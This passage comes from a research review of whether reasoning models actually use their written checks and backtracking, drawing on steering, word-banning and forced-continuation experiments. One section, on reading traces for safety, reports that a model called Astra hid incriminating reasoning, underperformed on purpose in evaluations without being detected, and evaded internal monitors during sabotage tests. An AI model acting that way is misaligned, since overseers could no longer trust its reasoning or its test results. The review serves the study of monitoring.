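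Most of the low-scoring steps were calculations, but some were checks. In one example, a model finds that the side of an octagon is $10\sqrt{2} - 10$, or about 4.14 inches. It then writes "Wait", works out the square root to more decimal places and gets 4.14 again. Every sentence of this check scores below 0.005. Zhao and colleagues give several such examples, but they don't report what share of checks is decorative.

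### Making a model use its own check

Zhao and colleagues also looked for a direction that controls whether a model uses a step. Their TrueThinking direction is the difference between the means of steps scoring at least 0.9 and steps scoring zero. They apply it to every token of one step at a single layer.

The researchers tested the direction in two ways. When the model had answered correctly despite an altered step, they added the direction to see whether the answer became wrong. When an altered step had led the model to a wrong answer, they subtracted the direction to see whether the answer became right. The table shows how often the answer flipped, with the rate for a random vector of the same length in brackets.

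| Distilled model | Dataset | Right to wrong (added) | Wrong to right (subtracted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AMC | 55% (4%) | 56% (27%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH | 50% (2%) | 69% (30%) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | AMC | 18% (4%) | 35% (21%) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | MATH | 14% (5%) | 54% (48%) |

The direction came from AMC problems, so the MATH results show that it transfers. Zhao and colleagues say it had a far stronger effect than random vectors in the second test, which is true for Qwen but not for Llama on MATH. All the figures come from the best layer, which makes every method look better. The first test also counts any wrong answer, including one that doesn't follow from the altered step, so some of the flips could come from general damage to the model.

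A further experiment came closer to testing self-correction. The researchers altered the earlier steps but left a correct, decorative check in place, and kept only the cases where the model ignored the check and answered wrongly. Adding the direction to the check recovered the right answer in about 51% of these cases at the best layer. Random vectors fixed between 21% and 77% of wrong answers in the second test above, depending on the model and dataset, so disturbance alone may explain part of this result. Steering the model towards using a step raised its attention to that step by 193% on average, while steering it away lowered attention by 32%.

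### Useful steps with low scores

A useful step can still get a low score. The researchers cut the trace immediately after the step, so the score leaves out the effect of anything the step would have led the model to write next. Early in a long AIME solution, the probability of the final answer may be close to zero whatever the current sentence contains, so that sentence would score near zero even if all the later working relied on it. This may be one reason later steps scored higher on average.

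A late step can also score highly for the wrong reason. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports an experiment with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which is not reasoning-trained. After solving problems correctly, the model received its own steps followed by a wrong answer line, and it gave the wrong answer 69% of the time. If reasoning-trained models behave similarly, a check that ends by restating the answer could score well because of its last line, even if the checking is poor.

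Redundancy is another complication, because a check can be worthwhile even if it rarely changes anything. If a model's first answer is right 90% of the time, at least 90% of its checks can only confirm the answer or replace it with a wrong one. The scoring method partly accounts for this by altering the earlier steps, but it leaves the question intact, so the model may solve an easy problem again from scratch, as it may have done in the tests of silent recovery.

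Written reasoning seems more likely to affect the answer on harder problems. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), almost every response on AIME contained at least one consequential step, while fewer responses did on GSM8K and MATH-500. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* describes a similar pattern within traces, which often move from provisional guesses to a stable answer in a single step. Later steps don't change that answer's probability.

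A check that confirms a right answer shouldn't change it, so an unchanged answer alone doesn't show that the check was decorative. Zhao and colleagues compare the original check with one that contains wrong numbers. A model that relied on the check should become less confident in its answer when the altered check disagrees with it, unless the model detects that the new numbers are wrong.

Some of the alterations are easy to recognise. In one check of a trigonometric identity, the researchers changed a 1 to a 4 and an exponent from 2 to 4, which made the line plainly false. Nemotron3-Nano's confidence in its answer barely changed. The model may not have used the check, or it may have detected the error and discounted the check.

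*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes three responses to an altered reasoning step by letting the model continue after it. In its example, a woman with five apples buys three more, and the researchers change the three to a seven. The model can ignore the change and write 8, correct it explicitly, or carry it forward and write 12. The first two responses both give the right answer, so scoring only the answer doesn't show whether the model ignored the altered step or corrected it.

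### Cause and justification

*Schrödinger's CoT* (2026), a study from Brown University, suggests that altering a written step can change how the model uses that step. Kang, Musker and colleagues asked whether written steps cause a model's answer or justify an answer reached another way. They tested OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B on 256 additions of three-digit numbers, all in the same format. For 111 + 435, the trace adds 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, then 5 to get 546.

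The researchers changed one number at a time and recorded what the model wrote next. If 511 became 611, a model that relied on that number should write 641. On average, the model followed the altered number 39.3% of the time. Even when it only had to copy the final sum, it copied the altered version about half the time and otherwise gave the original answer. The researchers infer that when it gave the original answer, it had already determined that answer independently of the trace. But they altered only one number at a time, so the model could also have recovered the sum from other numbers in the trace.

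They then let the model finish its reasoning after each change and labelled 60 of the continuations by hand.

| What the model did | Share | Researchers' reading |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3% | reasoning |
| Carried the error through to a wrong answer | 3.3% | reasoning |
| Added a step that made the error fit the right answer | 10.0% | justification |
| Gave the right answer without accounting for the error | 13.3% | justification |

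In one especially clear justification, the model wrote "252 + 500 - 325" after the researchers had changed a number in 252 + 175. This expression uses the altered number and still equals 427, the original sum, so the model must have had the answer, or a way to get it, before it wrote 325. The explicit corrections are harder to interpret. The model may have detected the error from the sum alone, or from a conflict with an answer it already had.

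The last experiment tested whether the model reads an altered step differently from a normal one. For the second addition in the trace, the model followed the altered number 21.1% of the time when it could attend freely. When the researchers forced it to use attention patterns from unaltered traces, it followed the altered number 73.3% of the time. With attention patterns from other altered traces, the figure was 14.7%, so fixing the patterns doesn't by itself explain the increase.

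The model apparently relies on this step in normal use but gives it less attention once the number looks wrong. A test that only altered the text would have wrongly classified the step as mostly decorative. The same problem could affect the True-Thinking Score, and the TrueThinking direction may work partly by restoring attention that the model had withdrawn from a step that looked wrong. Neither group tested this. The Brown study covers one easy task, and the effect was weaker for most other steps in the trace.

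### Changes of course in ordinary traces

Another approach, which doesn't edit the traces, compares answers from traces that change strategy with answers from traces that don't. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, D'Aliberti and Ribeiro used RL to train small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. They used GPT-4o to identify the traces that switched strategy partway through, and also tested DeepSeek-R1.

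| Model | Task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | mathematics | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | mathematics | 5.0% | 54.3% | 20.4% |

Most of the shifts in the study occurred in Rush Hour puzzles, but the small Qwen model solved almost none of those puzzles, so these results are little help in judging whether shifts improve answers. The DeepSeek-R1 results are also doubtful. An accuracy of 54.3% is very low for MATH-500, where the best models exceed 95%, and elsewhere the paper reports a shift rate of at most 0.25% for R1.

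In mathematics, part of the accuracy gap arises because harder problems cause more shifts. Comparing attempts at the same problem reduced the small Qwen model's gap from 18 points to 8. The remaining gap doesn't show that shifts do harm, because a model may be more likely to change course when an attempt is already failing. Shifts could correct some of those attempts and still be associated with low accuracy. Training also raised this model's accuracy on mathematics only from 31% to 35%, so the results may not apply to models with more extensive RL.

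Prompting the model to reconsider looked more useful. The researchers ran each problem again with the words "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." The small Qwen model's average accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6% on mathematics, but by only 0.45 points on crosswords. In mathematics, 50,574 answers went from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong.

These counts are less impressive as rates, because about 23% of the wrong answers became right and about the same share of the right answers became wrong. Accuracy rose because the model started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, a model that was already right more than half the time would gain nothing or lose accuracy. Every wording the researchers tried asked the model to reconsider, so the effect of the request itself remains unclear.

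In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), a similar prompt cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a logic benchmark from 87.5% to 65.0%, but raised it on GPQA from 0% to 40%. Guessing on a multiple-choice test would score well above zero, so the second pass may only have helped the model produce a usable answer. Each test had only 40 questions.

### First answers and missed revisions

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) found in *First Try Matters* that models mostly repeat themselves after their first answer, which is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' counts of repeated proposals. They studied four models trained with RL and four trained by distillation, and collected 3,427 mathematics traces from each. A language model marked every line that gave a candidate answer, and human reviewers accepted 94% of a sample of its markings.

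Over 90% of later candidate answers repeated the previous one, whether it was right or wrong. In most cases, less than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The text after the first candidate used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised final accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. A gain of this size can still matter. If 80% of first answers were right, a three-point gain would correct 15% of the errors.

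Reflection may help more during training. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on traces that ended after one to six candidate answers, keeping total training tokens equal. Training on six candidates instead of one raised average accuracy by 4.05 points. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later corrections for 0.3.

Varying the share of problems with a wrong-to-right change in their traces from 0% to 100% had no consistent effect on accuracy or on the chance of correcting a wrong answer. In two pairs of models, RL also mainly improved first answers, by 7.7 points in a 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, while the gain from later reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points, respectively.

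A model may also find a better answer and then drop it. In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) looked for this in eleven models solving 400 rebus puzzles, which represent words through pictures, sounds and the arrangement of characters. They tracked each model's candidate answers, the clues it used, and whether those clues supported the answer. An improvement could be a better answer, better use of the clues, or both.

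Depending on the model, the traces abandoned between 7.7% and 60.2% of the better states they reached. In 33% to 67% of traces that identified a conflict between the answer and the clues, the model did not revise effectively. Every model's final answers were still more accurate than its first answers. Qwen 3.8 Max, for example, corrected 22.8% of its wrong first answers and changed 5.9% of its right ones to wrong ones. The comparison between models is less reliable because GPT-5.6 Sol's visible reasoning, which averaged only 105 characters per puzzle, is probably a summary of a longer trace.

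Guo and colleagues then tested whether earlier reasoning made models more likely to keep a wrong answer. They stopped two Qwen models after each had identified a conflict, then had them continue with or without their previous reasoning. Both versions included the puzzle, and the one without the reasoning also included a standard note of the evidence and the conflict.

| Model | Earlier reasoning | Kept the wrong answer | Reached the right answer |
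|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus (60 cases) | kept | 56.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus (60 cases) | removed | 25.0% | 18.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max (44 cases) | kept | 47.7% | 11.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max (44 cases) | removed | 9.1% | 15.9% |

Removing the earlier text made both models abandon wrong answers much more often, so the text clearly affected the answer. But they usually switched to another wrong answer. Removing the text also caused more errors where the model had been right. Generating three fresh continuations helped Qwen 3.7 Plus find the right answer in 16 of 60 cases, but it chose that answer in only 10 of those 16. A model can therefore fail separately at noticing a conflict, finding a better answer and choosing it.

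### Reading traces as a safety check

Developers also read reasoning traces to detect misbehaviour, usually with another model as the monitor. A sentence such as "let me verify this" is weak evidence that the answer depended on a check, so a monitor shouldn't treat a result as safer because such a sentence appears in the trace. Repeating the calculation independently would give better evidence that the result is correct.

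A trace with decorative steps can still be useful for monitoring. If a model has already decided to do something harmful and the trace reveals the plan, a monitor can catch the plan even if writing it had no effect on the decision. The greater danger is that the trace omits the relevant information. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines monitorability as the extent to which a trace contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour.

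By this measure, Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 3, 2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

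OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. But the system card also reports lower monitorability in the company's standard evaluations, which include conditions without pressure to evade monitoring. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as calling the decrease "substantial".

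OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and suggests that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the evidence that written steps matter more on hard problems, where a model is less likely to reach the answer without them. It also means a trace that shows no sign of harm is least reassuring when the harmful action is easy. OpenAI aims to keep its models' reasoning readable, but concludes that auditors also need methods that don't rely on the trace.

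## What happens to accuracy when backtracking is suppressed

If most written checks leave the answer unchanged, suppressing them should reduce accuracy only slightly. *Backtracking is Decorative*, a study in ICML's 2026 listings, reports that removing the internal signal that drives backtracking in models trained with RL roughly halved how often they backtracked, without changing their accuracy. The result held in several model families and for both mathematical and other reasoning. The study's abstract doesn't give the models, tests or accuracy figures, so the experiments may have missed a small loss.

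The abstract's conclusion that backtracking is not part of how RL improves reasoning is stronger than the experiment supports. It is easy to confuse the claims that the average backtrack is useless, that the ability to backtrack is useless, and that training a model to backtrack did not improve its accuracy.

Suppose a model backtracks 5,000 times over 1,000 problems, and 30 of those backtracks each correct the answer to a different problem. The average backtrack is then nearly useless, but the model would score three percentage points lower without backtracking. Even if removing backtracking did not lower accuracy, it could have helped the model find right answers during training, and those answers could have improved the model's first attempts.

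### Why halving is a weak test

Halving the rate of backtracking would probably reduce accuracy only slightly, even if backtracking helps. Kang, Deng and colleagues found that everything after the first candidate answer added 1.4 to 3.5 points to accuracy. If removing half the backtracks removed half of that gain, accuracy would fall by 0.7 to 1.75 points. At 80% accuracy on 500 problems, the standard error is about 1.8 points, so a loss of this size would be hard to detect.

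Suppressing backtracking could reduce accuracy even less because backtracks tend to come in groups. *Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features* finds backtracking in only 3% to 10% of reasoning chunks, and one instance makes another nearby more likely. If four backtracks respond to the same mistake and each independently has a 50% chance of being removed, all four disappear only one time in sixteen. The intervention may also remove the backtracks the model was least likely to make and leave the best-justified ones.

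Eliminating backtracking entirely would be a stronger test of the ability, but a more forceful intervention is also more likely to damage the model in other ways. Researchers could remove the signal in stages and track accuracy on problems where the model's first answer is usually wrong. They could also track accuracy on easy problems to check for general damage.

Other work on internal directions also suggests that models backtrack more than they need to. Cheng and colleagues shortened traces by steering models towards confidence, with little change in average accuracy. In *Reasoning Models Reason Inefficiently*, Khullar and Panda targeted directions associated with inefficiency and reported better trade-offs between length and accuracy. They still concluded that backtracking can help a model reach the right answer.

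### A sensor, an evaluator, a gate and an actuator

*Backtracking is Decorative* also maps the circuit behind backtracking in a single model. The circuit has a sensor, an evaluator that tracks whether the current reasoning is correct, a gate that combines the two, and an actuator that produces the word "Wait". The change of course is determined before the model writes that word. According to the abstract, the base model already has the sensor, evaluator and actuator, and RL adds the gate.

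This division could explain why the direction from base Llama made the distilled version backtrack but not the base model itself. The direction might supply an input to a gate that the base model lacks. However, the distilled model was trained by distillation, and according to the abstract, the gate comes from RL.

The gate is also diffuse: low-rank steering does not recover it, while high-rank interventions do. The rank is the number of independent directions along which an intervention can change the activations. Adding one steering vector has rank one. A rank-$r$ intervention could copy $r$ directions from a model with the gate into one without it,

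$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \sum_{i=1}^{r} \bigl(u_i \cdot (x' - x)\bigr)\,u_i,$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the activations without and with the gate, and the $u_i$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1. If the difference $x' - x$ were spread evenly over 200 directions, copying one of them would restore 0.5% of its squared length, and copying 20 would restore 10%.

Unlike a gate, which responds to its inputs, a fixed vector is also applied at the same strength whether the current line of reasoning is right or wrong. It could make "Wait" more frequent without putting the word where it is needed. According to the abstract, how the sensor and evaluator combine depends on the domain, and a preregistered framework predicted the gate's sign in every domain tested. If a change of sign means that the same evidence encourages backtracking in one domain and discourages it in another, no single fixed vector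 could replace the gate in both.

*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) seems to suggest the opposite, but both findings can hold. It reports that keeping only a rank-one part of the weight changes made by RL recovers much of the trained model's reasoning, including its use of "But" and "Wait". The effect of a rank-one weight change depends on the input, as does the effect of Ward, Riechers and Shai's small additions, and many such changes across a network can alter the activations along many directions.

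### Banning the words

A cruder way to suppress backtracking is to stop the model from writing the words that introduce it. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, banned 17 words, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "check" and "again". They listed every token containing one of these words, removed false matches such as "Ohio" for "oh" by hand, and lowered the scores of the remaining tokens until the model would almost never choose them.

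The table shows accuracy on AIME 2025 for three models that the researchers class as RL-trained, though QwQ-32B also had supervised fine-tuning. "Reasoning skipped" means the model was given a prompt meant to make it answer without a reasoning trace.

| Model | Normal | Words banned | Change in length with ban | Reasoning skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 66.7% | 68.0% | −31% | 40.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 59.3% | 62.7% | −23% | 31.3% |
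| Qwen3-32B | 66.7% | 64.4% | −14% | 20.0% |

The ban shortened the traces and reduced accuracy little or not at all, whereas skipping the reasoning lowered it a great deal. The small differences mean little, since AIME has 30 problems and two points over five runs is three attempts out of 150. The scoring may also hide some harm from the ban. Wang and colleagues marked a response wrong if it reached 32,768 tokens before finishing, so shortening the traces can raise the score just by letting more of them finish.

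The models still checked their work under the ban. In one example, Qwen3-32B noticed a false root, discarded it, and tested its solution in both original equations. Without the ban, it worked through essentially the same algebra five times. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these models can do without the banned words, and perhaps without many repeated checks, but it provides little evidence about a model that cannot check at all.

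Under the ban, the distilled models Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B fared worse than Qwen3-32B on AIME 2025, losing over 12 points, but did about as well on the easier AMC problems. Wang and colleagues attribute the larger loss to distillation, which may leave a model dependent on the form of the traces it was trained on. Size could also explain it, because all three distilled models are smaller than Qwen3-32B.

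Results from other distilled models also vary with difficulty. When Galichin and colleagues banned ten words, R1-Distill-Llama-8B lost more than half its accuracy on AIME. But in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025), penalising eight words, including "wait" and "but", barely lowered the accuracy of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B across five levels of difficulty, and shortened responses by about 1,000 tokens each. The study also found that inserting a single "wait" made further uses of the word about 100 times more likely over the next 20 positions.

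### Forcing another "Wait"

The best-known evidence that backtracking helps comes from an experiment that added it. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (*s1*, January 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning traces from a Google Gemini model, without RL. Whenever the resulting model was about to end its trace, they replaced the closing marker with "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two "r"s in "raspberry", but after the added word it recounted and found three.

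Forcing the model to continue raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, or two more problems solved out of 30. Gains levelled off after six forced continuations, and forcing the model to continue too often could send it into repetitive loops.

| What followed the blocked marker | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker not blocked | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| No added word | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
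| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

With "Wait", the model solved only one more AIME problem than with "Hmm". The row with no added word is more informative because it separates the effect of continuing from the effect of the word, which Tsui's similar experiment did not do. Continuing without an added word did not help, and it lowered the MATH-500 score by 2.8 points.

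Later studies found less benefit. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) argues that most of s1's apparent gain from longer reasoning reflects low accuracy in runs where a cap on length forces the model to answer too early. With more than four added "Wait"s, the model's accuracy fluctuated as it switched back and forth between answers. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B stayed at 77.8% on AIME 2024 after one and two added "Wait"s, and it kept its previous answer about 98% of the time at each stage.

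Forcing a model to keep reasoning can also lower its accuracy. In *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), repeated forcing lengthened R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's traces from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens, while accuracy on AIME 2024 fell steadily. The study attributes this decline to the extra text often overwriting useful partial work.

Training affects how a model's accuracy changes when it is forced to continue reasoning. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B that received different further training. The version trained with the paper's method improved with up to six forced continuations and dipped at eight, while another version got worse throughout.

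Muennighoff and colleagues left open whether RL-trained models would gain more, and *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) still lists the question as unresolved. *Budget Internalization* (2026), which studies RL under a fixed token budget, reports a discouraging result. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, forcing added about 2,600 to 2,700 tokens per response, but accuracy had already levelled off at limits of 16,000 tokens in mathematics and science and 32,000 in coding.

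These failures are weak evidence that a model's own backtracking is unhelpful. A forced "Wait" comes when the model is about to stop, whether or not anything is wrong, while a spontaneous one can come partway through the work in response to a possible error.

### Tasks that reward going back

Whether backtracking is worthwhile also depends on the alternative. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, 2025) compared it with making several independent attempts. They trained small transformers from scratch on Countdown and on hard Sudoku puzzles. One type of model learned from complete records of a search algorithm, including its dead ends. The other learned only from correct solutions and made many attempts at each puzzle at test time.

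With equal computation, the direct model did better on Countdown and the backtracking model did better on Sudoku. The researchers counted a puzzle as solved if any of the direct model's attempts was right, which assumes a perfect checker. That assumption is reasonable for these puzzles but not for most mathematics problems, which require some way to choose among the attempts.

The difference between the tasks fits an argument in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025). If each of $n$ steps is right with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, a direct attempt succeeds with probability

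$$p^n.$$

A four-number Countdown puzzle needs three operations, while a hard Sudoku has about 60 empty cells. If each step is correct with probability $p = 0.95$ (an invented value), a direct attempt would succeed 86% of the time on Countdown but about 5% on Sudoku. A model that can return to the last sound position doesn't have to get every step right on the first try. Qin and colleagues likewise attribute the contrast mainly to the depth of the search.

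On Countdown, the backtracking model also did worse because it copied a search algorithm that solved only 57% of the training puzzles, and it made many of the same mistakes. Increasing its size from 3 million to 144 million parameters did not help, whereas the direct model kept improving. Writing out every step may also have hurt accuracy, since a version trained on records that skipped one step of the search performed about as well as the direct model.

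A task must also let the model recognise a mistake. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to revise their own answers without outside feedback. This is a prompted second pass, not backtracking within a trace, but the tasks differ in how easily a model can check an answer. In the SAT task, a model must find true and false values that satisfy a logical formula, and a proposed solution is easy to check. BBEH contains varied reasoning problems, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) contains expert-level questions. The last two columns, calculated from the paper's figures, show the shares of wrong and right first answers that changed.

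| Model | Task | Accuracy before and after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | SAT | 34.6%, 65.0% | 50% | 6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | SAT | 78.6%, 92.7% | 68% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | BBEH, multiple choice | 35.0%, 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | HLE, multiple choice | 11.0%, 13.5% | 12% | 77% |

On SAT, the models corrected many wrong answers and changed few right ones to wrong ones. On HLE, Claude Haiku abandoned most of its right answers, so its small gain looks more like guessing again than correction. Across BBEH subtasks, the average gain correlated with how easily answers could be checked (0.65) and how much reasoning the subtask needed (0.54), as rated by two language models.

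Giving a model the option to backtrack can even reduce its accuracy. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) let models undo moves in spatial puzzles. Weaker models, including R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, gained 1.1% to 2.7% in accuracy, while stronger ones such as GPT-OSS 120B lost 1.8% to 5.8%. The stronger models rarely used the option, so bad backtracking can't easily explain their losses. In the original format, they gave the whole solution at once, and they also did worse when that format was changed in other ways.

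### What training to backtrack contributes

Suppressing a behaviour in a finished model can't show what that behaviour contributed during training. Qin and colleagues came closer to testing this by continuing to train both Countdown models with RL on the same puzzles. The backtracking model rose to nearly 70%, well above the 57% achieved by the search it had copied, and its mistakes became less like that search's. The direct model improved to about 42% on a single attempt, but its attempts became less varied, so extra attempts helped less. Learning to backtrack had initially put the first model at a disadvantage on Countdown, but it helped the model gain more from RL.

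Other results suggest that RL's gains come from something besides backtracking. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), the base and RL-trained models differ most in how they predict the first two tokens of a response. Giving the base model the opening that RL makes more likely recovered most of the accuracy gain. This opening comes before there is anything to backtrack from, although it could lead the model into a style that includes more checking.

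*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) replaces a base model's token wherever an RL-trained model prefers another. Replacing only 1% to 4% of tokens recovered the whole gain from RL training. Intervening only where the base model was uncertain worked nearly as well, which suggests that a base model already has much of the information about where its tokens need replacing. But the replacement tokens came from the trained model, and some of them could have begun a check.

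RL may also improve where a model backtracks without making it backtrack more. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) finds that RL barely changed the overall rate of backtracking but increased it in successful attempts. Supervised fine-tuning cut the average from 24.2 to 14.4 backtracks per attempt. The paper concludes that RL redirected backtracking towards problems the model could solve. The same pattern could also arise if RL enabled the model to solve harder problems, which need more backtracking.

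*BODHI* (2026) tests the ability more directly by putting models in situations where they need to recover from a wrong step. In about 2,500 maze positions where the only way forward was to reverse the last move, RL-trained models were better at backtracking than distilled ones. When the researchers inserted an irrelevant step into partial mathematics solutions, RL-trained models also reached the right answer more often than their distilled counterparts, by 4.2% to 7.4% in three cases and 29.1% for Qwen2.5-32B. A benchmark average can hide this advantage if a model rarely makes mistakes it could repair. But the mathematics test counted only final answers, so some of the recoveries may have involved no written backtracking.

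A more decisive experiment would train two copies of the same model with RL, one normally and one with backtracking suppressed throughout, then test both on hard problems with backtracking suppressed. If they reached the same accuracy, backtracking during training would have contributed little to what the model learned.
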